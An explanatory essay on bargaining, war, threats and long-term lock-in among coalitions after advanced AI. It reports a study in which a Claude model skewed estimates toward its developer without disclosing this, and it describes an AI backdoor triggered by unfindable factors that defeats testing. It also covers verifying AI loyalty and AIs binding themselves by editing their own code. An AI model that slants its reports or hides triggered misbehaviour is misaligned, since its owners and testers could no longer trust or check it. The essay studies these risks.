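The benefits depend on people's preferences. At present, people who learn that a charity does an enormous amount of good per dollar rarely move much of their spending to it. If everyone will always devote, say, 5% of their resources to shared aims, cooperation makes those resources go further but doesn't increase the 5%. Some people might also prefer narrower bargains. A nationalist who values the good of their nation 100 times as much as the good of everyone gains more from an agreement with a billion compatriots than from one with all 10 billion people. Shared aims can also be bad, such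 as punishing wrongdoers far too harshly.

### How much of the possible value a divided future would reach

We can judge whether trade makes the whole future good by comparing it with the best feasible future, which *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) defines as one so good that our chance of doing better is only one in 10,000. A mostly great future has at least half that value, and a near-best future has at least 90% of it.

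Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether trade could produce a mostly great future if only some people, perhaps as few as one in a million, come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. Readers who don't believe in a correct moral view can substitute the view they would hold after ideal reflection. Their answer depends on what the correct view is like, and on whether anyone carries out threats to create things that others find terrible.

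In that case, trade leads to a mostly great future if the correct view is bounded, meaning that the value of good things approaches a ceiling. If 1% of all resources is enough to get close to the ceiling, a minority can buy that amount or already has it. This holds even if the view gives bad things much more weight than good ones, or counts them on a separate scale, though threats would do the most damage according to such views.

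Trade probably doesn't lead to a mostly great future if the correct view is linear. A coalition with linear values and a tenth of all resources gets about a tenth of the possible value, plus whatever it can gain from swaps and hybrids. Other linear coalitions would want the same galaxies, so those gains would probably be small. The result then depends mostly on what share of resources people with the correct view had before trading.

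Moorhouse and MacAskill's rough guess is that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic values, then perhaps one in 100 of the people with linear values of any kind is altruistic. They expect the larger share because few people today care about what happens on the scale of galaxies, and those who do are unusually altruistic. If people with satiable values sold most of their resources, altruists might end up with about 1% of everything. If the altruists all held the correct view, the future would then reach about 1% of its possible value on that view, however smoothly trade worked.

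According to the argument about moral public goods, people with many different linear values might agree to devote nearly everything to what is really best if they all cared about it slightly. Forethought thinks this is fairly plausible if there is a correct moral view, since many people might give that view at least some weight. But people might instead agree on something less good, for instance creating happy human-like minds when very different minds could experience much more joy from the same resources.

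MacAskill estimates that if humanity survives, the future will on average reach 5% to 10% of its possible value. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he put the figure below 1%. Some of the arguments about trade and moral agreement raised his estimate to close to 10%, and further analysis lowered it slightly. The estimate is a personal judgement about all futures in which humanity survives, including those with a single dominant power and those in which rivals carry out threats. An average of 7% could mean that almost every future reaches 7%, or that one in fourteen is close to perfect and the others are nearly worthless.

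The estimate also relies on MacAskill's belief that only a narrow range of futures comes near the best. Someone who thinks a world without poverty, disease or war would already be about as good as possible should be much more optimistic, and would see far less room for trade to improve the outcome.

### Who is left out of the bargain

Trade improves the world by the standards of those who trade. If one coalition pays another to give up a rainforest, people elsewhere who loved it may think the world has become worse. Ord expects such losses to be smaller than the gains if people with all sorts of views take part. He also thinks our moral views probably cluster around the correct one, so trades that satisfy them should usually make the world better. He may well be right, but trade could still leave the world far below its potential.

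A moral view can influence a bargain only if somebody with resources holds it. Animals and most digital minds would own nothing, so they would depend on resource owners who cared about them. If only a few people run each coalition, it is less likely that any of them will have noticed something important that the rest have missed.

Majority rule inside a coalition can also prevent good trades. A majority might ban something it disliked only slightly but a minority valued above everything else. The minority could have compensated the majority for permitting it if the law had allowed such a deal.

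### Wealth may make owners harder to satisfy

Trade worked best when a 90% coalition wanted only the solar system and let a small coalition have the galaxies, but that case may be a poor guide to what very rich owners want. In Forethought's example with 10 billion people, anyone deciding alone spends the first $400 on basic goods and the rest on simulations. Someone with $400 would therefore seem to have satiable values, even though the same person with $10,000 would spend 96% of it on simulations, a linear aim they had all along.

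If many owners have an aim like this, growing wealth will turn them from easy trading partners into rivals for the same matter. The aim needn't be altruistic. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people might want endless copies of themselves, or might collect galaxies as others collect coins. Some might want larger galactic works of art than their rivals. These rivals could at least agree to build half as much each, which would keep their ranking the same and free resources for other uses.

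Present-day billionaires provide weak evidence that wealth doesn't make people mainly altruistic. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away roughly $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. They probably reinvest most of the rest, so charity makes up a larger share of what they spend, perhaps 20% to 50%.

Alternatively, most people may have no linear aims at all, however rich they become. Nobody knows what people would want after getting millions of times richer and thinking about it for a very long time with superintelligent help. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this ignorance could make agreement easier now, because people who don't know what they will eventually want may accept a fair procedure that they would later reject.

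That is a reason to bargain early. Before space settlement begins, the 90% coalition might give up the distant galaxies for a slightly larger part of the solar system and consider that a good deal. If its owners later found they wanted the galaxies, they would regret the deal and might still be strong enough to break it.

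## When coalitions would threaten or fight instead of trading

A coalition that regrets a deal, or that never liked its share, may try to take more by force. But fighting destroys resources that the two sides could have divided, so there should nearly always be some division that both prefer to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon worked out when such a division exists and why governments that understand this might still go to war.

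### The deals that both sides prefer to war

Suppose the 60% coalition fights the other two together. It has a 60% chance of winning, the winner takes everything, and each side's war losses are equivalent to 10% of all resources, whoever wins. On average, the large coalition can expect 60 − 10 = 50% from fighting, and the other two 40 − 10 = 30% between them. Both sides therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives the large coalition between 50% and 70%. If *p* is the large coalition's chance of winning, *a* is its war losses, and *b* is the other side's, the range is *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*.

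Fearon measures the costs of war against what a side would gain by winning. If neither side wants much that the other has, there is a wide range of settlements that both would prefer to war, even when a war would do little damage. The range is wider still if war would end profitable trade.

This gives more reason to expect peace than to expect steady shares. If a new weapon raised the large coalition's chance of winning to 80%, the range would move to 70–90%. The large coalition could then expect more from fighting than its present 60%. The other two would do better to hand over ten percentage points than to resist, so the division would change without a war.

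### Secrets and bluffs

The range can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the large coalition thinks it has a 75% chance, and the other two think they have a 55% chance. The large coalition wants at least 65% and the other two want at least 45%. These demands add up to 110%, so no split can satisfy both sides.

The coalitions could share what they know and agree on one estimate, but each side gains by bluffing. Since any coalition can announce that it is strong and determined, its rivals learn nothing from the announcement. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had expected bluster from St Petersburg and took little notice. Mobilising an army is more convincing, but it can start the war it was meant to prevent.

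Some secrets also lose their value once revealed. In 1904 Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. But Russia had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and Japan couldn't explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work.

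AI delegates might reduce this problem. Two delegates with the same information should reach similar estimates, and they may be better than people at learning from a rival's behaviour. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders concluded from a rival's firmness in a crisis that their own side was weaker than they had thought. Two coalitions could also give their secrets to an AI system that both had inspected, and have it report only each side's chance of winning. That might not be enough, because a coalition that learned its chance had fallen from 40% to 10% would look for the reason, and might find the software flaw its rival had planned to exploit.

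Owners also need an honest estimate of their odds in a war from their own delegate. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein et al., 2026) tested whether AI models' values affect their answers to practical questions. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would pop when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, its developer, than when the user was thinking of investing in OpenAI. It mostly didn't disclose this influence. A delegate that favoured war, or favoured the company that built it, might skew its estimate in the same way.

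With more than two coalitions, one might also fight to show the others how determined it is. The 60% coalition might attack the 10% coalition mainly to impress the 30% one, or the smallest might fight a war it expected to lose to deter others from attacking it. Delegates that could prove their determination without fighting would have less need to do this.

### Promises that don't bind

Two coalitions can agree on each side's odds of winning and still fight because neither can trust the other to keep a deal. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because the victim can't retaliate.

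Suppose the large coalition would win 75% of the time if it struck first and 45% of the time if its rivals did. It would need at least 65% of what is in dispute to prefer peace, but its rivals would attack unless it accepted 55% or less. No division satisfies both sides when striking first changes the odds of winning by more (30 points here) than the two sides' combined costs of war (20 points). Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare and that first-strike advantages mostly narrow the range of divisions both sides would accept, which makes other disagreements more dangerous. Weapons that make both total victory and total defeat more likely could discourage war among coalitions that mainly want to survive.

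AI could make surprise attacks more tempting, since an attack on a rival's software might succeed before any person knew it had begun. AI could also let delegates prove that they would never strike first, but the proof would have to cover every weapon the coalition owned, including any controlled by a different system.

Shifts in power create a similar problem over a longer period. Suppose a coalition has a 30% chance of winning a war now and will have a 70% chance in a few years. Today, both the coalition and its rival would rather accept a permanent division that gave the coalition between 20% and 40% than fight. Once the coalition is stronger, it can demand up to 80%, and the rival will do better to accept than to fight. The rival can expect 60% from attacking today, compared with 20% if it waits. Unless the years in between are worth a great deal to it, the rival will attack now to avoid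 the later settlement, even if it doesn't fear an invasion.

The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) identifies large, rapid shifts in power as common to several problems of this kind. A coalition that grows at 10% a year while its rivals grow at 9% changes the balance of power slowly, but one that doubles its factories every month changes it quickly. The fast-growing coalition might avoid an attack by sharing part of the source of its new strength, such as the design of its factories. It could also build delegates that can't demand more than 40%, if its rivals could verify that limit. But the fastest shifts may come early in the transition, before anyone knows how to inspect a delegate thoroughly enough to verify it.

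Territory can also change the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin apparently thought he needed some tiny Finnish islands to defend Leningrad. Finland refused to give them up, largely because it expected him to use them to demand more, and this led to a war that both sides had wanted to avoid. Orbits close to the sun might be just as important strategically to the coalitions. Fearon found that the problem disappears if the sides can trade such territory in slices small enough that no single slice changes the odds of winning a war much.

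Some stakes seem impossible to divide, such as control of a joint AI system that will enforce a treaty. A coalition with a 60% chance of winning a war over such a stake would still do better with a 60% chance of winning it in a lottery, because a lottery destroys nothing. Fearon notes that Mafia families have avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate building contracts. Powell likewise argues that when stakes can't be divided, there are still deals that both sides prefer to war. But each side needs to trust the other to accept the result if it loses.

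AI delegates might bind themselves to a lottery more reliably than governments can, but only if their owners allow it. A dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War. Probably nobody suggested that the two candidates take turns as king, because people would have found the idea outrageous. A loyal delegate would respect its owner's refusal to gamble with a holy city or a ban on creating minds that suffer, even if it led to war.

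### How much winning is worth

A coalition's values affect whether it would risk a war. Suppose a coalition securely holds 30% of all resources and, if it fights, has an even chance of winning or losing everything. If it values resources linearly, fighting is worth 50% to it, or 40% after subtracting 10% for damage from the war. It gains by fighting unless its rival offers it at least 40%.

Now suppose the coalition's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of its share, and defeat would leave it with 1%. Even if war destroyed nothing, the gamble would be worth only as much as a guaranteed 10% (the square root of 100 × 1), so the coalition keeps its 30%. If defeat would leave it with 9%, it would be indifferent between fighting and keeping its share. A victor known for treating the defeated generously might therefore face more challengers.

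The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that abundance favours sharing, because when there is vastly more to divide, securing a large share matters much more than getting the rest. Suppose a coalition values each doubling of its resources equally and holds 30 of the world's 100 units. Victory in a war would give it all 100, and defeat would leave it with 10. Ignoring losses from the fighting itself, it would fight if its chance of winning were above 48%. If peace instead brought thousandfold growth, the coalition could keep 30,000 units for certain or fight for all 100,000. If defeat would still leave it with 10, it would fight only if its chance of winning were above 87%.

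This works because defeat shuts the loser out of the growth. If the loser kept 10% of the larger total, the coalition would again fight whenever its chance of winning exceeded 48%, however large the total became. Growth also does little to restrain coalitions with linear values, which in this example would fight even with less than a one-in-three chance of winning, with or without growth. Drexler's argument is therefore strong for a pension fund that wants its members to be safe and comfortable, but weak for owners who want as many galaxies as possible.

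Spite would make it harder to find a split that both sides prefer to war. In the first war example, any share from 50% to 70% for the large coalition could prevent war. If each side valued its rival's losses as much as its own gains, only a split of exactly 60/40 could, because the damage war did to its rival would make up for the damage it suffered. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity that works on preventing enormous suffering from advanced AI, studies how traits such as spitefulness and sadism arise in language models.

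### Threats and offers

A coalition may be able to gain from its strength without fighting. In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) treats threats and promises as conditional moves that can be used for deterrence or compellence. Deterrence discourages someone from acting, as when a coalition says it will retaliate if attacked. Compellence makes someone act, as when a coalition says it will attack unless a rival hands over a port.

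Deterring a rival is often easier than forcing it to yield. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a selection of passages from the economist's book, gives the example of a driver who parks across a road, leaving the other driver to decide whether to crash. A driver who threatens to ram a car already in the way lacks this advantage. Coalitions that already hold their territory are like the parked driver, which helps protect the original division.

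Unlike an ordinary offer, a threat can leave its target worse off than if the party making it didn't exist. If one coalition offers chips for energy and its rival refuses, the rival is no worse off than if nobody had made the offer. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatening to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without Alice.

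Trade and extortion can be hard to tell apart. When the smallest coalition pays the larger one to ban digital minds that suffer, the payment is ordinary trade if the larger coalition wanted those minds for its own purposes, but extortion if it planned to create them only to be paid not to. Compassion makes a coalition vulnerable to extortion, because a threat to hurt other beings works only on those who care about them.

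### When 1% demands half

The discussion of *The strategy-stealing assumption* raised the case of a minority that threatens to destroy everything unless it gets an equal share. Suppose the minority has 1% of resources and the majority 99%, and both value resources linearly. If the majority gives in, each gets half. If it refuses and the minority carries out the threat, both get nothing.

The minority gains on average if the majority is more than 2% likely to give in, because a 2% chance of getting half is worth the 1% it already has. The majority can't copy the strategy. If it threatened to destroy everything unless the minority surrendered its 1%, it would be risking 99% to gain 1%, so it would need to be more than 99% sure of success.

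Nash's bargaining rule, which splits the gains from a deal according to what each side would have without one, explains why half is a natural demand. A credible threat of total destruction means both sides would have nothing without a deal. If both value resources linearly, the rule then divides everything equally, whatever each side started with.

If the majority is certain that the threat is real, it does better in that one encounter by giving in. But another minority could then demand half of what is left. After giving in five times, the majority would have about 3% of everything. The better protection is to ensure that no group with 1% can destroy everything, which may be difficult if attacking is much easier than defending.

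### Why rare threats could matter so much

Giving in to threats moves resources to people who are willing to make threats. Forethought points out that those who hold the correct moral view may be less willing than others to make them, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

Executed threats could do far more damage. Suppose trade raises the value of the future from 60% to 90% of the best feasible level, but executed threats use 1% of all resources to create suffering. On a moral view that weighs good and bad equally, this subtracts about one percentage point, and trade is still well worth having. On a view that counts the suffering a hundred times as heavily as the good that the same resources could have produced, it subtracts a hundred points and leaves the future worse than nothing. On that view, executed threats that used only 0.3%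 of resources would cancel the whole gain from trade.

Some views lead to this result without such a large weight. A view might hold that the value of good things has an upper limit, that the badness of bad things has an equally large limit, and that we should count the two separately. If a small fraction of resources is enough to reach either limit, a rich civilisation in which some threats are carried out would reach both, and the total value would be zero.

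Nobody has a good estimate of how likely such threats are. Forethought says it hasn't looked into the subject closely, and that researchers are reluctant to publish on it because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

### Racing to commit

A threat works best on someone who hasn't yet promised to ignore it. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) calls agents that choose purely by expected consequences bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to any credible threat unless their reputation is at stake. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel leaves the other no good choice except to swerve.

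Such agents therefore have a reason to commit early, before thinking carefully or learning what others have done. If both drivers throw away their steering wheels at once, they crash. Similarly, two owners could end up with the stubborn agents described earlier, which each hold out for 60% and so can never agree. DiGiovanni, who works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, points out that this can happen if it takes time to verify what the other side has built.

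The same thing can happen to agents that only want to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that commit to punishing bullies but use different theories of what counts as bullying. The disagreement can be small. In the previous section's example, one coalition values every unit equally and the other's satisfaction grows with the square root of what it gets. Nash's rule gives the first coalition about 67 of 100 units. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, which gives each side the same fraction of the most satisfaction it could get, gives the first about 62. If the first insists on 67 and the second insists on 38, they go to war because their demands exceed the total by 5 units.

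The coalitions could prevent most such wars by responding less drastically to unfair demands. If the first coalition demanded 67 units, the second could agree 92% of the time and refuse otherwise. The first would then get about 61 units on average, slightly less than the 62 it could get by asking for what its rival considers fair, so it would gain nothing by asking for more. An honest disagreement about what is fair would lead to war only 8% of the time. This requires both sides to adopt the softer policy before they commit to a harsher one.

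Some people have objected that clever AIs would see the danger coming, but *The Commitment Races problem* replies that the pressure to commit early might make them act before they were clever enough. It also argues that human experience is a poor guide, because an AI may be able to make an unbreakable vow by altering its own code, which a person can hardly do, and may have less reason to worry about its reputation or about retaliation. Kokotajlo, who wrote it, wasn't certain that commitment races would be a big problem. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued in April 2025 that superintelligent AI could avoid them. Within days, its author added a note about a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposed solution might keep small overlaps between demands from turning into disasters.

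The coalitions might do better than these examples suggest if they bargain gradually and in the open. The greatest risk may come from governments that build crude rules into their first powerful delegates, such as an order to retaliate with full force against any extortion, with no definition of what counts as extortion.

### Refusing to pay

The simplest defence against threats is never to concede. If the minority with 1% knows that the majority will refuse, it can only lose by threatening. Refusing 99% of the time would also be enough, because the minority could then expect only 0.5% from threatening, which is less than the 1% it already has.

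Schelling observed that a severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect a potential victim. A coalition could forbid its own delegates to pay without needing anyone else's agreement. He also noted that a firm may use a collection agency partly so that debtors' pleas and threats can't reach it. Coalitions could similarly build delegates that negotiate trades but can't receive threats, though such a delegate might also miss a rival's honest warning.

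A policy of refusing to give in to threats won't deter anyone who doesn't know about it, doesn't believe it, or wants to carry out the threat anyway. It also requires a coalition to let terrible things happen that it could prevent by giving in. The owners might then overrule their delegate, and a rival that expects them to do so has a reason to threaten.

### Making failure less terrible

The Center on Long-Term Risk is working on ways to make failed bargaining less destructive. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The agents don't need to agree on what a fair division would be.

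One version is a surrogate goal. Suppose the 10% coalition fears that rivals will threaten to create suffering minds. It builds a delegate that also dislikes something harmless, such as large metal cubes in orbit, and dislikes it slightly more than the suffering. A rival that wants concessions then does best by threatening to build cubes. The delegate concedes as much as it would have to the original threat, so the rival loses nothing by switching. If bargaining fails and the rival carries out its threat, it builds cubes instead of creating suffering minds.

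The rival has to believe that the delegate's dislike of cubes is real and that the delegate, not its owners, will decide whether to give in to a threat. DiGiovanni adds that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making other commitments. If developers adopt the sensible-looking safety rule that an AI can't change its values without human approval, a war that kills everyone who could approve would also prevent the AI from ever adopting a surrogate goal.

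In another version, two coalitions bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they simulate the war and honour the result. In this section's first example, the large coalition could expect 60% and its rivals 40%, compared with 50% and 30% from a real war. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

A coalition might refuse such an arrangement because its rival may demand more when failure would do less harm, or may bargain harder against anyone known to accept simulated wars. The two sides may also disagree about which simulation to use. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé showed in 2024 that agents would agree to one type of safe Pareto improvement if each commits independently, can verify how the others would have responded to different commitments, and doesn't expect others to punish it for taking part.

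Those conditions address the incentives to join, but a simulated war would also face two of the older problems. An accurate simulation must include each side's secret weapons, which neither side wants to reveal. And the losing coalition would still have its real army, so something has to stop the coalition from using it.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that people or early AIs will make commitments that rule them out. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether AI models endorse such commitments, first in conversations and later in negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents. So far it has reported only an informal finding that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even when given a lot of background material. This is weak evidence of how delegates with much greater abilities would bargain,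 but it is a reason not to let today's models make permanent commitments.

### A law against threats

The coalitions could agree to outlaw extortion. This would help most of them, but a coalition that is good at making threats and has little to fear from other coalitions' threats would lose by signing. The others might have to pay it to join, which would reward the behaviour they were trying to stop.

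They would also need to agree on what the law forbids. A trade embargo, a demand for a better price and a plan to build suffering minds can all put pressure on a rival, and every coalition would want to ban the methods that worked best for the others. Forethought doubts that a legal system could reliably prevent destructive threats while being both stable and acceptable to everyone. An enforcer could make it stable only by threatening violators with a loss greater than what they stood to gain, and the coalitions would have to be sure that nobody could turn that enforcer against them.

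## Could the division be made permanent?

An enforcer that nobody could turn against the coalitions would prevent threats, and it could also hold each coalition to its share of resources for a very long time, as the sixth premise requires. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in detail that something like this is possible in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They call a feature of the world locked in at a given time if it was notably uncertain before then how the feature would turn out in the long run, and much less uncertain afterwards because far fewer outcomes still have a real chance.

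Under this definition, people may still be able to change what is locked in. The three coalitions might sign a treaty that they could cancel by unanimous agreement, and then never agree to cancel it. Toby Ord's earlier definition, which requires that change be almost impossible, might not cover that treaty. Lock-in also doesn't have to freeze anything. A treaty that let the largest coalition's share vary between 55% and 65% would still rule out most of the shares it might otherwise have had.

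The coalitions could make their shares, their goals, or their rules for trade permanent, and any of these could last without the others. If they fix only the shares, a coalition with 10% of everything keeps that share, but whoever controls it later may prefer golf courses to rainforest. If they fix only the rules, such as a ban on seizing property, a coalition could still sell nearly all it owns.

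The scenario requires lasting rules, and shares that change mainly when their holders agree to a trade. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill warns that people's values might also stay the same, though the scenario doesn't require this, because people may become able to edit their own beliefs and choose their children's preferences. A religious zealot could then become permanently certain of a doctrine, and a society could make sure its descendants never question its morals.

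### A treaty with its own interpreter

MacAskill describes how a single dominant power could keep a constitution in force indefinitely:

1. It builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives this AGI the means to do so. For example, it could design all police and military AIs to obey the constitution and to refer unclear cases to the AGI.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places.
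4. As the enforcing AIs learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that they still have the same goal.

The original is valuable because written rules go out of date. In 2014, a bill in the US Congress defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that an AI-run attack might involve no soldiers and end sooner. If the people who wrote a rule had discussed thousands of unusual cases with an AGI before they died, others could ask the stored AGI what the writers would have wanted in such a case.

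To judge a new case, the AGI has to learn about it, and learning might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest waking several fresh copies, presenting the evidence to each in a different order, and having them compare their conclusions. Copies that know less could question those that know more. If some argument kept confusing them all, the institution could choose a safe but imperfect answer and keep its AIs away from that argument in future. A very cautious institution might halt philosophy and technology altogether. That could work, but it would preserve any mistake that philosophy or science might have exposed.

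Tests can't catch everything. For example, an AI might plan to misbehave only when it sees the factors of a certain enormous number. It could easily check the factors by multiplying them, but testers couldn't find them and so couldn't test how the AI would react to them. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore supervise the AI in unprecedented situations and use tools that reveal what it is thinking, if such tools become good enough.

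### How many copies are enough

Keeping the AGI's data intact is the easy part. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of being damaged each year, and the institution ends each year by restoring all copies to match the majority. With three copies, the chance that most are damaged in the same year is about 1 in 3,400. With eleven, it is about 1 in 2.3 billion, so the chance of losing the data within a million years is about 1 in 2,300. With 21 copies, the chance of losing it within a trillion years is about 1 in 31,000.

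This relies on the copies failing independently. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would have to spread them over several continents and eventually several planets. An enemy could attack them all at once. If the first AGI misunderstood the treaty, each of the 21 copies would misunderstand it in the same way.

The arrangement could last a million years without being that reliable at the start. MacAskill imagines a government that is fairly sure of staying in power for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, and then uses those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose there is a 1% chance of failure in each period. If every period lasts ten years, a million years contains 100,000 of them and failure is practically certain. If each period is instead twice as long as the one before, seventeen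 periods cover the million years, and the chance of surviving them all is about 84%.

### What rivals would have to check

A dominant power can follow these steps alone. MacAskill thinks two rival countries could do much the same with a treaty, but each would also have to verify that every police and military AI on both sides was loyal to the treaty. He expects this to become possible, at least in principle, once people can read an AI's goals from its internal workings.

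Existing proposals are more modest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that states may refuse to limit their AI unless they can check that others are doing the same, since a state that holds back alone may fall behind. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments might spend billions of dollars on cheating. Inspectors could count AI chips, or rerun a declared computation to confirm that a country had run it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips with features that would let states prove they were following agreed rules. Other states, rather than the chips, would enforce the rules by retaliating against any state that failed to provide the proof.

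Counting chips and repeating computations can show which systems a coalition built, but not what those systems would do in a war. Even inspectors who could read an AI's goals perfectly would still have to find the AI. Suppose a coalition declares a million military robots, of which a thousand are secretly disloyal to the treaty. If such inspectors checked 5,000 at random, they would have a more than 99% chance of catching at least one disloyal robot, but they would learn nothing about robots in an undeclared bunker. Whether a small hidden force matters depends on how much damage it could do before the others responded.

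Promises are especially hard to believe when one side expects to become far stronger. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use a decisive lead in AI to destroy them. A penalty that looks huge today might be trivial to a country that AI had made a thousand times richer. The country's intentions might also change, because new leaders take over or the existing ones find they like overwhelming power.

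One of their more speculative suggestions is to keep many American AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Choosing the right number of chips would be difficult, because a politically acceptable number might be too small to deter anyone. But a promise that doesn't completely reassure rivals might still keep them from attacking first if they doubt that the United States will get such a lead, or expect to catch up later.

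In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse considers other ways to enforce a division between great powers. The powers could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations, as long as each could see what the others were doing and no single violation could be decisive. Each could hand over some decisions to AIs that are bound to retaliate or to enforce the treaty against their own side. Or the powers could jointly build an impartial AI-run military without merging into one agent, though that military would need to be stronger than any one of them.

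The choice between these matters a great deal for the 10% coalition, because it can't do much to punish a coalition six times its size. It would need a joint enforcer, a reliable ally or very good defences.

### Why earlier regimes didn't last

No government has lasted anything close to a million years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that this is weaker evidence about the future than it seems, because AGI could remove several of the reasons governments have ended.

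When rulers die, their successors often want different things. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AI delegates don't age, and medicine might stop their owners from ageing too, which could remove this source of change. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power only about four years longer, so most probably lost power for other reasons.

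One such reason is revolt. Many coups succeed because soldiers or police join in or stand aside. AI soldiers that were reliably loyal to the treaty would do neither, and unarmed citizens could hardly defeat them. Their loyalty would protect the division between coalitions, but also any small group that had seized power inside a coalition.

New technology also changes who holds power and what people believe. Farming favoured hierarchies, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Such upheavals should end once people have discovered every important technology. Finnveden and colleagues think that, before then, a coalition that already dominates the world would have little to fear from new inventions, because its rivals would start too far behind. This argument is much weaker if three coalitions hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the power, since a good enough weapon could let the second overtake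 the first.

Outside attack is the hardest cause of collapse to remove. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because it lost a war. A world government has no outside rivals, at least on Earth, but each of three coalitions has two. Coalitions can also destabilise one another peacefully. According to Caplan, members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

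The argument for lasting stability is much stronger for a single dominant power than for three coalitions. A division among rivals can last only if they have either a treaty that binds them all or a technology that makes conquest not worth attempting.

### Defence and distance

A technology of the second kind would create defence-dominance, meaning that it takes far less to hold resources than to seize them. Suppose an attacker uses up three units of its own resources for each unit it captures. The 60% coalition could conquer the 10% coalition, but it would use up 30 to gain 10 and end up with 40. It would have no economic reason to attack, though it might still do so because it hated what the smaller coalition was doing or feared what it might invent. Conquest would be impossible only if the larger coalition had to use up more than six units for each one it captured.

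Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill suggests that a defensive advantage might last if it still held once nothing important was left to invent. Settling other stars might make it last, because an invader would have to cross several light years to reach a defender with plenty of time to prepare.

But distance also isolates the defenders. If a star's nearest ally is five light years away, a call for help takes five years to arrive and the help takes at least another five. The 60% coalition could meanwhile send forces from a hundred of its stars against one. The division may therefore be safe only if a single star can hold out against a much larger force.

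If stars can do this, whoever owns them at the start can keep them indefinitely without a treaty, so the method of allocating them would matter a great deal. Giving each star to whoever reached it first would favor the coalition with the best rockets at that moment, while an auction would favor the richest bidders. The stars could be claimed soon after superintelligence arrives. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies at close to the speed of light.

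Settlers who went that far could no longer consult the people who sent them. Finnveden and colleagues think the settlers' values could stay the same anyway, because each expedition could carry an exact copy of the original goals and a procedure for settling any differences when colonies met again. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will probably have put all but the nearest few dozen galaxies out of reach. Anyone who alone controlled the galaxies still within reach by then would never meet an outsider again.

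### What could still upset the division

The enforcing AI might not be properly aligned with the treaty. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires only a fairly easy form of alignment, because human-level AI would be enough and a dominant institution could ban any faster system that was less trustworthy. The institution could therefore spend years examining each AI. Rival coalitions could safely use such slow methods only if all of them agreed to, because a coalition that skipped the checks could pull ahead.

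Discoveries could make the treaty irrelevant even if everyone obeyed it. Suppose the coalitions divide the sun and the nearby stars, and someone later finds an energy source worth a hundred times as much as all of them combined. If the finder keeps it, the treaty covers only about 1% of the resources. A treaty that divided all resources, known or unknown, would avoid this but reduce the reward for searching.

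The owners might also want to revise the treaty themselves. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except changes its members endorse, such as those reached through democratic votes or moral reflection. This seems better than freezing every clause, but the coalitions would have to decide who can approve a change. If all three must agree, the smallest cannot be outvoted, but any one of them can stop the others from correcting a terrible mistake. Requiring only a majority by share would let the 60% coalition rewrite the treaty alone.

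Competition among settlers is another danger. Robin Hanson's 1998 paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, which Finnveden and colleagues cite as an alternative to their own picture, describes a scenario of space colonisation with significant variation and selection. Suppose 99% of colonies spend part of their resources on what their owners care about and found two new colonies per generation, while 1% spend everything on expansion and found three. If new colonies behave like their founders, the ratio of expanders to other colonies grows by half each generation. After twelve generations, expanders would make up about 57% of the newest colonies.

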